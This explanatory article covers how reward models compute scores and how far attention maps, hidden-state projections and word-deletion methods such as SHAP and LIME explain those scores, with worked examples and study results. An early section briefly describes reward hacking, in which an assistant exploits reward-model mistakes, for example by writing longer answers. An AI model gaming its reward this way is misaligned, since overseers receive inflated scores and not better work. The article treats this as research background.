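# Explaining reward models with attention maps, UMAP projections of hidden states and heat maps of criterion conflict

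## What a reward model computes and which parts of it can be drawn

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a score, a single number that estimates how much people would like that response to that prompt. Companies that build chat assistants train reward models to replace human judges during reinforcement learning, the stage in which an assistant tries out answers and gets a reward for each. This stage needs far more judgements than a team of people could give.

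*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that most later reward models follow. OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, which were used to fine-tune GPT-3. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained the reward model on these rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning changed the fine-tuned model so that its answers scored higher, with a penalty for straying far from its original version.

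The penalty is there because reward models make mistakes, and an assistant trained hard enough for a high score will exploit those mistakes instead of giving better responses. This is called reward hacking. A familiar example is an assistant that writes longer responses because the reward model favors length. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, describe a hypothetical score that comes 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length, a split that a developer cannot see from the score alone.

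Researchers have tried to explain a reward model's score with three kinds of picture: attention maps over the words, two-dimensional maps of the model's internal states, and heat maps of where criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness agree or conflict. How much each can explain depends on which part of the computation it shows.

### From text to score

A reward model begins as an ordinary language model, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one by a long list of numbers called its hidden state. The text passes through a stack of layers, each of which updates every hidden state in two steps. In the attention step, the layer computes for each token a set of positive weights, summing to one, over that token and the ones before it. It then uses these weights to average information from those tokens and adds the result to the token's hidden state. In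 the other step, a small network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately and adds its own result. Because attention covers only a token and the ones before it, only the last token's hidden state can take in the whole prompt and response.

A language model uses that last hidden state to predict the next token. To get a reward model, Ouyang and colleagues removed the output layer that makes the prediction and trained the network to put out one number instead. Write h for the last token's hidden state after the final layer. The score is then

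r = w · h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as h, the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up", and b is a constant. The list w is the reward direction, and w and b together make up the score head. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an open reward model that Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, took apart, the network has 32 layers and h has 4,096 entries.

Suppose h has three entries, with w = (1, −0.5, 0) and b = 0. If response A ends in h = (3, 2, 7), its score is 3 − 1 + 0 = 2.0. If response B ends in h = (2, 2, −4), its score is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1.0. The two hidden states differ most in their last entry, but that entry adds nothing to either score. In general, moving h changes the score only if part of the movement is along w. With 4,096 entries, there are 4,095 independent directions at right angles to w, and moving h in any of them leaves the score unchanged. Two responses can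 therefore have hidden states that are very far apart and still get the same score, so distance on a map of hidden states does not necessarily indicate a difference in score.

### A score needs a second score

The training data consist of preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, of which annotators chose one and rejected the other. (A ranking of four responses yields six such pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36.) The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a person would choose A over B:

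P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.0, the gap is 1. Since e^−1 is about 0.37, the model gives a probability of 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%, that people will choose A. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training then penalises the model according to how little probability it gave to the choice that annotators in fact made:

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) = log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen))

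If the annotators chose A, the loss on this pair is 0.31; if they chose B, it is 1.31. The size of the loss gradient with respect to each score is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave to the actual choice, which is 0.27 if they chose A and 0.73 if they chose B. The gradient is therefore almost three times as large here when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The annotators' choices are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and reward models trained on their choices predicted them with 72.4% accuracy. A score predicts the judgment of a particular group of people who often disagree.

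Both formulas depend only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 100 to both scores gives 102.0 and 101.0, but the gap is still 1 and the probability is still 73%. The constant b drops out for the same reason. Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own sample answers averaged 0. Because both answers in a pair always respond to the same prompt, the shift could differ for every prompt without changing the loss. Nothing in the training therefore makes a 2.0 on a cookery question comparable with a 2.0 on a legal one.

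This means there is a good answer to why one response scored 1.0 higher than another, but not to why a single response scored 2.0. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) raises the same objection to standard explanation methods, which usually need an output that means something by itself. The paper explains only comparisons.

The size of a gap between two scores does matter, because doubling a gap of 1 raises the probability that the higher-scored response is preferred from 73% to 88%. But typical gaps differ between models. Nadaf measured average gaps of roughly 4 to 10 points on Skywork and 0.02 to 0.10 on Wang and colleagues' ArmoRM, so raw differences from two reward models should not be plotted on the same colour scale.

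### Helpful, truthful, harmless

No term in the loss refers to a particular quality of a response. Annotators choose a response, and the reward model combines whatever influenced their choice into one number. Researchers' names for these influences come mainly from two papers. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) describes an aligned AI as helpful, honest and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues adopted that framework, but used "truthful" instead of "honest" in their instructions to labellers for the final evaluation.

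A helpful output, according to those instructions, follows the user's intention and helps with the task. That includes answering the question the user meant to ask, asking for clarification when an instruction is too confusing, and not rambling. A truthful output is accurate and does not mislead. For example, a truthful summary adds no details that its source lacks, and a truthful answer to a question with a false premise rejects the premise. A harmless output does not harm people physically, psychologically or socially, or damage property, the environment or institutions that human wellbeing depends on.

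The change from "honest" to "truthful" was deliberate. Honesty is whether a speaker's assertions match what the speaker believes, while truthfulness is whether they match the facts. A witness who sincerely misremembers a date is honest but not truthful. Ouyang and colleagues saw no way to find out what a language model believes, so they measured whether its statements were true. Askell and colleagues use a broader notion of honesty that includes accuracy. Their honest assistant gives accurate information, is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and does not overstate its abilities. A row for honesty in one chart and a row for truthfulness in another may therefore measure the same thing or different things.

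A criterion conflict occurs when two criteria rank the same two responses in opposite orders. If someone asks how to build a bomb, working instructions are the more helpful response and a refusal is the more harmless one. Askell and colleagues distinguish conflicts like this, where one person's request threatens others, from conflicts within a single person's interests, such as honest feedback that hurts. They argue that conflicts within one person's interests are superficial if helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness all come down to what is best for that person, and that conflicts between people are harder to explain away.

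Labelling instructions determine how labellers settle such conflicts. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to put helpfulness first for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation. The evaluation instructions made an exception for an output that was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice. The InstructGPT reward model learned from the helpfulness-first labels, so it has that order of priority built in, but nobody can recover the order from a score.

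### Nineteen heads instead of one

Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM to score the qualities separately. They took a single-score reward model with the Llama-3 8B architecture, froze all its layers, and fitted 19 linear heads to the last token's hidden state. Each head has its own weight list w_i and predicts one kind of rating on a scale from 0 to 1. These heads resemble probes, the small classifiers that interpretability researchers train to read a property from hidden states, but the heads predict ratings instead of classes, and their outputs go into the final score.

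The ratings came from eight datasets. There are two helpfulness heads, because human annotators rated one dataset and GPT-4 rated another under a different rubric. Truthfulness and honesty have separate heads, and five heads concern code. No head is named "harmlessness", so that label on a chart of ArmoRM is a new name for something else. The closest head is "beavertails-is-safe", which was trained on safe-or-unsafe labels.

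To rank responses, the model combines the 19 ratings into one score. A second small network, the gate, takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to one. Wang and colleagues wanted safety to weigh heavily on prompts that invite unsafe answers and lightly on mathematics problems. In an invented example with two heads, response A rates 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety, and response B rates 0.4 and 0.9. With weights of 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on safety, A scores 0.41 and B scores 0.75. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the same ratings give A 0.83 and B 0.45, so A now ranks first.

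Most of the heads correlate strongly with the verbosity head, so an average with non-negative weights would also have favored long answers. Before the weighting, Wang and colleagues therefore subtract from each rating a multiple λ_i of the verbosity rating, large enough to bring the adjusted rating's rank correlation with verbosity down to zero on one reference dataset. Some of the correlation may return on other data. They trained the gate with the Bradley–Terry loss on ten preference datasets. The resulting model scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs for reward models, compared with 83.6 for the single-score Llama-3 8B model.

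Because of the gate, ArmoRM's reward direction changes with the prompt. The gate uses the same weights for every response to a given prompt, so the direction for that prompt is the weighted sum of the lists w_i − λ_i w_verbosity. Nadaf approximates it with the plain mean of the 19 lists, which gives code readability the same weight as safety on every prompt. The gate was meant to avoid such fixed weights.

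Named heads give more information than a single score, but Jiang and colleagues object that each head's rating still needs explaining, since a low helpfulness rating comes without a reason.

### What each picture shows, and what it leaves undisturbed

An attention map shows the weights from the attention step. Every layer has several attention heads (unrelated to score heads), each with its own set of weights, so a map has to show one head or average over many. The weights describe how information moved between tokens on its way to h, and they are computed without the reward direction w.

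A projection takes h, or the hidden state at an earlier layer, for many responses and uses a method such as UMAP, t-SNE or principal components to give each response a position in two dimensions. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) has a related plot, which shows how far a response's representation lies from the centre of each of several preference dimensions. The paper interprets closeness as a sign that the score relies on that dimension.

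A conflict heat map has one cell for each pair of criteria. Depending on the map, a cell shows the correlation between the two criteria's scores, the share of response pairs on which both criteria favour the same response, or the cosine of the angle between their reward directions. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025), a paper on image generators, reports correlations for its training data and agreement shares for images from its trained models.

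No published work seems to include all three pictures for one reward model. Nadaf's software library is the closest to a common toolkit, but its main tools trace the score through the layers, split it into contributions and compare the directions of different criteria.

All three pictures are observational, because they record quantities from a model that runs undisturbed. An intervention changes the text or the model's internals and measures the effect on the score. Jiang and colleagues intervene on the text by having a language model rewrite a response to be, for example, less harmless, and then checking whether the preference flips. Interventions on the internals include ablation, which switches off part of the model, and activation patching, which replaces an internal value in one run with the value from another run.

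Observation and intervention can give different answers even when the observation is exact. Every layer adds its results to the hidden state, so in Skywork h is the sum of the token's starting representation and 64 other terms, one from attention and one from the MLP in each of 32 layers. Multiplying each term by w splits the score into contributions that add up to r once b is included (Nadaf folds a final rescaling step into w). Suppose the MLP in layer 20 contributes 0.5. If someone switches it off, the later layers receive a different input, and the score may stay the same or fall by much more than 0.5. A term from the first layer may contribute nothing directly to the score and still supply what every later layer needs. Nadaf tested three preference pairs per model and found that the size of a contribution did not predict the effect of patching in either Skywork or ArmoRM. An explanation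 is faithful if it names what the output depends on, and only an intervention tests that directly.

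## Attention maps of a reward model and how far they explain its score

An attention map of a reward model colours each word in a text by its attention weight, with stronger colours for larger weights. The model computes these weights while producing its score, but a large weight does not guarantee a large effect, so the most strongly coloured words may not be the reasons for the score. Whoever draws the map also makes several choices that change which words stand out.

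### How to draw the map

Each attention head turns every token's hidden state into three shorter lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update the last token, the head compares that token's query with the key of every token up to and including itself. The weight on token i is

α_i = exp(q · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j / √d)

where d is the length of the query and the sum runs over all the tokens that the last one can draw on. The exponentials make every weight positive and the division makes the weights sum to one. The head then outputs the weighted average of the values, Σ α_i v_i. If three tokens have comparisons (the terms q · k_i / √d) of 2.0, 0.75 and 0.05, their weights are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10.

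The head computes a row of weights like this for every token. Since the score depends only on the last token's final hidden state, a map meant to explain the score normally shows the last token's row.

A reward model with the Llama-3 8B architecture has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, so there are 1,024 rows of attention weights to choose from, one per head. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) average the heads of the last layer because they consider it the most relevant to the final prediction. Averaging can hide differences between heads. If one head puts nearly all its weight on "sorry" and another does the same for a full stop, the average shows the two tokens as equally important, even if only one of the heads adds anything along the reward direction.

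Attention maps of the last layer are also hard to interpret because, by layer 32, the hidden state at each position has already taken in information from earlier tokens through 31 layers. A strong colour on "refund" therefore marks attention to the hidden state at that position, which may contain as much information about the preceding sentence as about the word itself.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to trace the weights back to the input words by chaining the layers. Each layer adds its result to the old hidden state, so part of every token's information comes straight from its own previous state. Rollout represents this by mixing each layer's table of head-averaged weights, A, half and half with the identity table I, in which every token draws only on itself. It then multiplies the mixed tables together, from the last layer L back to the first:

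Ã = ½A + ½I

R = Ã_L × Ã_(L−1) × … × Ã_1

The last row of R is the map. Suppose a model has two layers and a text has three tokens. In layer 2, the last token puts weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 on tokens 1, 2 and 3. In layer 1, the last token puts practically all its weight on itself, and token 2 puts practically all its weight on token 1. Three common ways of drawing the map then give:

| Map | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (last) |
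|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 only | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Average of both layers | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Rollout | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

All three maps describe the same run of the same model, but token 2 has the most weight in the first and the least in the third. This is because half of what layer 2 received from token 2 had come from token 1. Only rollout follows information back through the layers, but its half-and-half mix is a convention, and it ignores the value vectors and the MLPs.

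The last choice is whether the maps share a colour scale. Only the gap between two reward scores is meaningful, so an explanation needs a map of each response. Because attention weights sum to one, the average weight in a 400-token text is a quarter of that in a 100-token text. A shared scale therefore makes the longer response look paler, while separate scales make the same colour stand for different weights. The responses also contain different words, so only the words of the prompt can be compared one by one.

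### Large weights that add little

A head passes on each token's value multiplied by its attention weight, but the map shows only the weight. For one head in the last layer with the weights from above, a token's direct contribution to the score is its weight multiplied by how much the score would change if the head passed on that token's value in full. This calculation ignores the MLP and rescaling that follow the head.

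| Token | Attention weight | Effect of the full value on the score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −3.0 | −0.30 |

An attention map would give token 1 the strongest colour and token 3 the weakest, even though token 3 contributes over 40 times as much as token 1. Token 3 also lowers the score, which a map of positive weights cannot show.

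One fix is to multiply each weight by the length of the value vector after the head has transformed it. *Order in the Court* (2021), which compares explanation methods, lists this among several proposed improvements on raw weights. It would fade token 1 if its vector is short. But a long vector at right angles to the reward direction would still get a strong colour while adding nothing to the score. Multiplying by the reward direction as well solves that and gives the kind of contribution that Nadaf computed, which did not predict the effect of patching. *Order in the Court* also cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask why it matters whether attention is faithful when saliency methods, which estimate each input's importance directly, already exist.

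Language models often put large weights on tokens that add almost nothing, like the weight of 0.70 in the example. They give a large share of their attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The usual explanation is that the weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to add still has to put its weight somewhere, and every later token can attend to the first one. If that token's value is close to zero, the weight barely changes the head's output.

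*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in two versions of Llama-3 8B used as judges of response quality. The first token of a response received 12.55% of the weight in one version and 8.25% in the other, while the second token received 3.35% and 2.11%. The preferred responses averaged 269 and 357 tokens, so an even split would have given each token about 0.4% or 0.3%. The first token received around 30 times that, although it usually belonged to a stock opening phrase. These sinks are at the start of the response, so removing the first token of the whole text from a map would not remove them.

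If the sink stays in the map, it uses up the colour scale and the other words look alike. Removing it and rescaling makes the map easier to read but does not make the remaining weights faithful. In the example above, removing token 1 leaves weights of 0.67 for token 2 and 0.33 for token 3, so token 2 has the strongest colour even though token 3 contributes three times as much.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

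The best-known experiments on how often attention weights and effects differ are from 2019 and used much smaller models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained networks with a single attention layer on top of a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. The tasks included judging whether film reviews were positive, finding diagnoses in hospital discharge notes and answering questions.

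They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which is the output's sensitivity to a small change in that word, and the change in the output after deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, τ averaged 0.37 for gradients and about 0.30 for deletion. On newsgroup posts, it was around 0.1 for both. Gradients and deletion generally agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention.

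For a simpler network, in which each hidden state depended on only one word, the agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. Jain and Wallace suspect that agreement is lower for the BiLSTM because it blends information from many words into each hidden state, while the map attributes that state's weight to a single word. If they are right, an attention map from the last layer of a reward model should be hard to interpret, since the 31 layers before it have already mixed information between words.

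In their other experiments, they shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times. The prediction often barely changed, even when the original weights had been concentrated on a few words. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value. For one negative film review, the original map emphasised "waste" and the alternative emphasised "was", but the network output 0.01 with both. They argue that when two such different maps go with the same output, presenting one of them as the reason for it is misleading. The diabetes notes were an exception, because a few words are almost enough to establish a positive diagnosis, and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

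Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the comparison with gradients and deletion but reject the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce the replacement weights. The average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights to match a single number, and its success is unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that a second explanation does not make the first one false, so attention may offer one of several possible explanations.

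In one of their own tests, they trained networks with all attention weights fixed to be equal. On news articles, the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) hardly changed, from 0.964 to 0.960, while on the diabetes notes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Where equal weights do just as well, the network does not need its attention, so finding that the weights can be shuffled harmlessly reveals little about attention in general.

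In another test, they trained a complete second network to match the first one's predictions with different attention weights. This worked on all four datasets they tried, although the alternatives were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. Finally, they gave the original and the alternative weights to a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter, and the alternative ones had lost much of it. (On one hospital dataset, anemia, the alternative weights did as well as the originals.)

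The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternative weights exist and that this is a reason for caution for anyone looking for one true, faithful explanation. They mainly defend attention as a source of plausible explanations, ones that make sense to a reader. Jain and Wallace, in a revised version of their paper, concede that the network's own attention mechanism might rarely produce their alternative weights, but maintain that a model should highlight all the plausible explanations if there are several. Someone who wants to know what a reward model's score depends on needs a faithful explanation, and both papers give reasons for caution about using attention for that. The best result for attention, the one with the simple network, shows that the weights are informative about the task, but not that a particular prediction depended on the highlighted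 words.

*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) disputes the defence of plausible explanations. It tested with human participants whether explanations drawn from attention improve people's understanding of a model, and concluded that attention cannot be used as an explanation.

Neither side in 2019 tested a transformer, the architecture behind today's reward models. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) examines the same question in transformer language models such as GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. It first verifies that an intervention has moved 16–24% of the attention weight, then tests whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Without the first step, an unchanged output might only mean that the intervention had failed to move the weights.

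*SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) documents cases in which the attention map of a model that processes both images and text highlights the correct region of an image, but the model's text describes the wrong attribute of what is there. By analogy, a strong colour on a false date in a response would not show that the reward model had detected that the date was false.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to reward models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that faithfulness tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary with the task and model.

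### Late attention in wrong decisions

*Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (Zang, 2025) is the most direct study of attention in reward models. Zang trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, and divided each test sequence (prompt plus response) into ten equal stages. Cumulative attention grew fairly steadily when the model ranked a pair correctly, but attention spiked in the late stages when it ranked a pair wrongly. Zang then masked the sequences stage by stage from the front. Accuracy stayed stable until about 80% of the text was masked, then dropped sharply.

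In Zang's interpretation, reward models attend too much to the end of the text and too little to the prompt. Zang calls this "attention hacking" and attributes it to causal attention, the rule that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

The masking result has a simpler explanation. Both responses in a pair follow the same prompt, which in HH-RLHF is often a conversation of several turns. If the prompt has 800 tokens and each response has 200, masking the first 80% removes only the shared prompt. Both responses are still complete, and one can often tell which is better without the prompt. Accuracy could therefore stay stable even in a model that relies heavily on the prompt when it is present, and would have to drop once masking began to remove the responses. A better test of whether the model uses the prompt would be to swap in an unrelated one and check whether the ranking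 changes.

Masking also produces a kind of text that may not have appeared in the reward model's training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness to require that an explanation predict the effects of interventions within a set tolerance, and that the model has been trained to handle the altered inputs those interventions produce. Without that training, a drop in accuracy may only show that the input was unfamiliar.

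The late spikes are harder to dismiss, but they are only correlated with ranking errors. Wrongly ranked pairs may differ from correctly ranked ones in other ways, such as response length, and a longer response fills more of the late stages. The paper's main text does not identify the layers or heads used for the plot, and that choice can change the plot completely. Causal attention stops tokens from drawing on later ones, but it does not force the last token to favour recent words. The last token can put any weight on any word, including the first, as attention sinks show.

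Zang also presents a word-level map for two responses to a customer whose order has not arrived. The chosen response apologises and promises an update within 24 hours, and the rejected one tells the customer to check the app and wait. For a reward model that ranked the pair correctly, the map shows large negative values between conflicting words, such as "expedited" in one response and "wait" in the other. The map for a model that ranked the pair wrongly shows no clear differences.

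This is a single example with two models. The map contains negative values, so it cannot show ordinary attention weights, which are never below zero. An ordinary reward model also processes the two responses in separate runs, so no token in one can attend to a token in the other. Zang notes this separation too and treats it as a flaw in reward models. The values in the map must therefore come from a comparison calculated across the two runs, and the model did not use that comparison to compute either score.

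Zang uses a second model, DeBERTa, as a teacher to correct both supposed flaws. DeBERTa processes both prompt–response sequences as one text, and each token can draw on every other. Zang had fine-tuned it on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that agree, conflict or do neither. During the reward model's training, Zang calculates what its attention would be if its tokens could also draw on later tokens and on the other response. A penalty is added for the distance between this simulated attention and the teacher's. The trained reward model still scores each response separately.

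The gains are real but smaller than the reported win rates. Zang trained one assistant with this reward model and another with an ordinary one, and GPT-4o compared their answers in five rounds of 100. On helpfulness prompts, the new method averaged 37 wins, 39 ties and 24 losses. Zang reports a win rate of 60.66%, which excludes ties (37 / (37 + 24)). Counting a tie as half a win gives 56.5%. Against InfoRM, the strongest competing method, the new method had 25 wins, 56 ties and 19 losses, a win rate of 56.8% excluding ties and 53% counting them as half-wins. On six tests of preference data unlike the training data, the new reward model averaged 68.08% accuracy, compared with 66.92% for InfoRM and 64.83% for the ordinary reward model.

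Removing the penalty on attention within each sequence lowered the helpfulness win rate from 60.66% to 52.45%, and removing the penalty on attention between responses lowered it to 58.44%. With a teacher that had not been fine-tuned on SNLI, the win rate was 54.14%, so what the teacher has learned evidently matters. But the penalty may work by passing on the teacher's knowledge of how sentences conflict, in which case the improvement would not show that late attention had caused the original mistakes.

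### Attention as a credit signal

Other researchers use a model's attention to decide which words should get the credit for a good response. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the assistant writes perhaps hundreds of tokens and then receives one score, with no indication of which tokens earned it. Chan and colleagues take the last token's attention weights in the reward model, rescale them to sum to one over the response, and give each token its share of the score:

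credit for token i = α_i × r

If the score is 2.0 and a three-token response has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the tokens receive 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. Chan and colleagues compared this with giving the whole score at the end and with spreading it evenly over the tokens. The average rewards during training were:

| Task | Whole score at the end | Even spread | Spread by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
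| Summarising Reddit posts | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Answering a single message | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

Like Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal weights, the even spread shows how much of the benefit depends on the attention pattern. For film reviews, all of the benefit depends on it, since spreading the score evenly was worse than not spreading it at all, while spreading it by attention was clearly better. For dialogue, the even spread accounted for 0.66 of the 0.77-point gain, or about 86%, so most of the benefit came from giving rewards more often. The difference for summaries is within the margin of error. An automatic judge also preferred the dialogue model trained with attention to the ordinarily trained one 69% of the time, but that comparison did not include the even spread.

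The method is flawed as an explanation of the score because it gives every token credit of the same sign, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. If a response gets a positive score despite one insulting sentence, and the last token attends heavily to that sentence, the insult gets a large positive credit. The shared sign is also arbitrary because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. Subtracting 3 from every score would turn a score of 2.0 into −1.0 and make the credits for that response negative.

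Training can still succeed when the attention weights pick out the wrong words. Chan and colleagues prove that an assistant that is optimal under the spread-out reward is also optimal under the original one, and their proof doesn't depend on where the weights come from. Success in training is therefore weak evidence that attention identifies what the score depended on.

Huang and colleagues apply the idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO computes an implied reward for each response by taking the log ratio of each token's probability under the assistant to its probability under a fixed reference copy, then adding up the log ratios. Huang and colleagues multiply each token's log ratio by |y| × a_t, where |y| is the length of the response and the weights a_t sum to one. If all the weights are equal, this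 reduces to ordinary DPO.

The weights come from the reference copy, which acts as a judge. Huang and colleagues give it the question and both responses and prompt it for a one-letter verdict, A or B. They take the last-layer attention from the verdict token to each token of the responses, average it over heads, and repeat this with the responses in the opposite order. They then set the first token's weight to the average to remove the attention sink. Unlike a reward model, this judge processes both responses in one text, so it computes attention between them.

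On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, to 60.77%, from 49.02% for ordinary DPO. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, it scored 52.06%, slightly below DPO's 53.98%. Weights from the first and last layers worked better than weights from the middle ones. Rollout, which includes the middle layers, lowered the AlpacaEval result to 54.84% and the Arena-Hard result to 48.23%. Restoring the sink lowered most results slightly but raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate to 61.14%.

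Huang and colleagues also got useful weights by having the model divide each response into parts and rate the importance of each part in words. This version scored lower than the attention-based one on AlpacaEval (57.95%) but much higher on Arena-Hard (61.41%), although they trained it on about a sixth of the data, for more passes.

In one of the two models, seven of the ten most heavily weighted tokens were words of judgment such as "True", "No" and "Negative". The weights sum to one within each response, so a word that makes up most of a very short answer, as "Yes" or "No" often does, gets a large weight however the judge uses it. The large weights therefore do not by themselves show that the judge attends to the words that decide whether an answer is right, though it may well do so in a yes-or-no question. Huang and colleagues do not claim that attention is interpretable, and their method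 needs only weights that improve training.

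## Changing the text to see which words move the score

An edit test changes the text, runs the reward model again and compares the two scores. This measures how the score responds to the change, which an attention map does not do. The test works on any model that returns a number, even if its internals are closed. Both versions of the response answer the same prompt, so the score's arbitrary zero point cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

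Michaud, Gleave and Russell made an early attempt to audit learned rewards in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020). They drew saliency maps of reward functions trained in simulated environments and found that the functions often relied on incidental features of those environments.

### Deletion, LIME and SHAP

The simplest edit is to delete one word, score the text again and subtract. Suppose someone asks about mixing bleach and ammonia, and the response is "Mixing them is not safe". Keep the first three words fixed and vary the other two. A reward model might give these (invented) scores:

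| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Mixing them is | 0.0 |
| Mixing them is not | 0.5 |
| Mixing them is safe | −2.0 |
| Mixing them is not safe | 2.0 |

Deleting "not" lowers the score from 2.0 to −2.0, an effect of 4.0. Deleting only "safe" lowers it from 2.0 to 0.5, an effect of 1.5. These effects add up to 5.5, although the two words together raise the score by only 2.0, because the words interact and each effect includes the full interaction. Deletion can also understate a word's importance. If a response gives the same warning twice, deleting either one may not change the score, so both look irrelevant.

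SHAP deals with this by means of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. It adds the words in every possible order, notes how much each word changes the score when it comes in, and averages over the orders. Here there are two:

- "not" first: the score goes from 0.0 to 0.5 to 2.0, so "not" adds 0.5 and "safe" adds 1.5.
- "safe" first: the score goes from 0.0 to −2.0 to 2.0, so "safe" adds −2.0 and "not" adds 4.0.

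The averages are 2.25 for "not" and −0.25 for "safe", which sum to exactly 2.0. For a text of n words, the value of word i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ r(S with i) − r(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other words and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly those words come before i.

"Safe" lowers the score by 2.0 when it stands alone and raises it by 1.5 after "not". SHAP averages the two effects to get −0.25, which is easy to misread. On a coloured map the word would look almost neutral, although the response makes no sense without it.

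LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many copies of the text with random words missing, scores them all, and fits a straight-line formula:

score ≈ β_0 + β_not z_not + β_safe z_safe

Each z is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is missing, and the fit gives more weight to copies closer to the original. Suppose the full text has a weight of 1, each copy missing one word has a weight of ½, and the copy missing both has a weight of ¼. The best fit then gives 2.83 for "not" and 0.33 for "safe".

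| Method | "not" | "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 4.00 | 1.50 |
| LIME | 2.83 | 0.33 |
| SHAP | 2.25 | −0.25 |

All three methods used the same four scores, but they do not all give "safe" the same sign. None of the results is an error, because the methods measure different things. Deletion measures how the score changes when a word is removed. SHAP divides the credit for the score among the words. LIME approximates the model near the original text, and its result depends on how fast the weights fall off with distance from that text. A chart of word importance is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which method produced it.

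Even twenty words have over a million subsets, so SHAP software has to sample them or treat neighbouring words as a block. Most of the subsets are also fragments that nobody would write, so a change in score may partly reflect unfamiliar input, as with Zang's masking test.

### Safety wording in a model that often ranks wrongly

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) applied both methods to reward models for HH-RLHF. They trained ten pretrained models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, five of which were already reward models, on the dataset's 160,800 training pairs. They report ROC-AUC, which measures how well scores separate two classes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With text alone, the models reached between 0.58 and 0.74.

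Oprea and Bâra then gave the score head four extra inputs: the response's length, a toxicity score, an indicator of refusal, and how similar the prompt and response were in meaning. The range rose to 0.66–0.84. A DeBERTa reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant was the best both times, and its share of correctly ranked pairs went from 72% to 83%. Toxicity was the most useful single addition (0.80) and refusal the least (0.76).

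The size of the gain is puzzling because the four features barely differ between chosen and rejected responses. Refusal rates are 72–73% in both groups, and average lengths are 956 and 940 characters. Oprea and Bâra attribute the gain to interactions between the features and the text. That may be right, but they report one figure per model, without error margins, and did not test the interactions.

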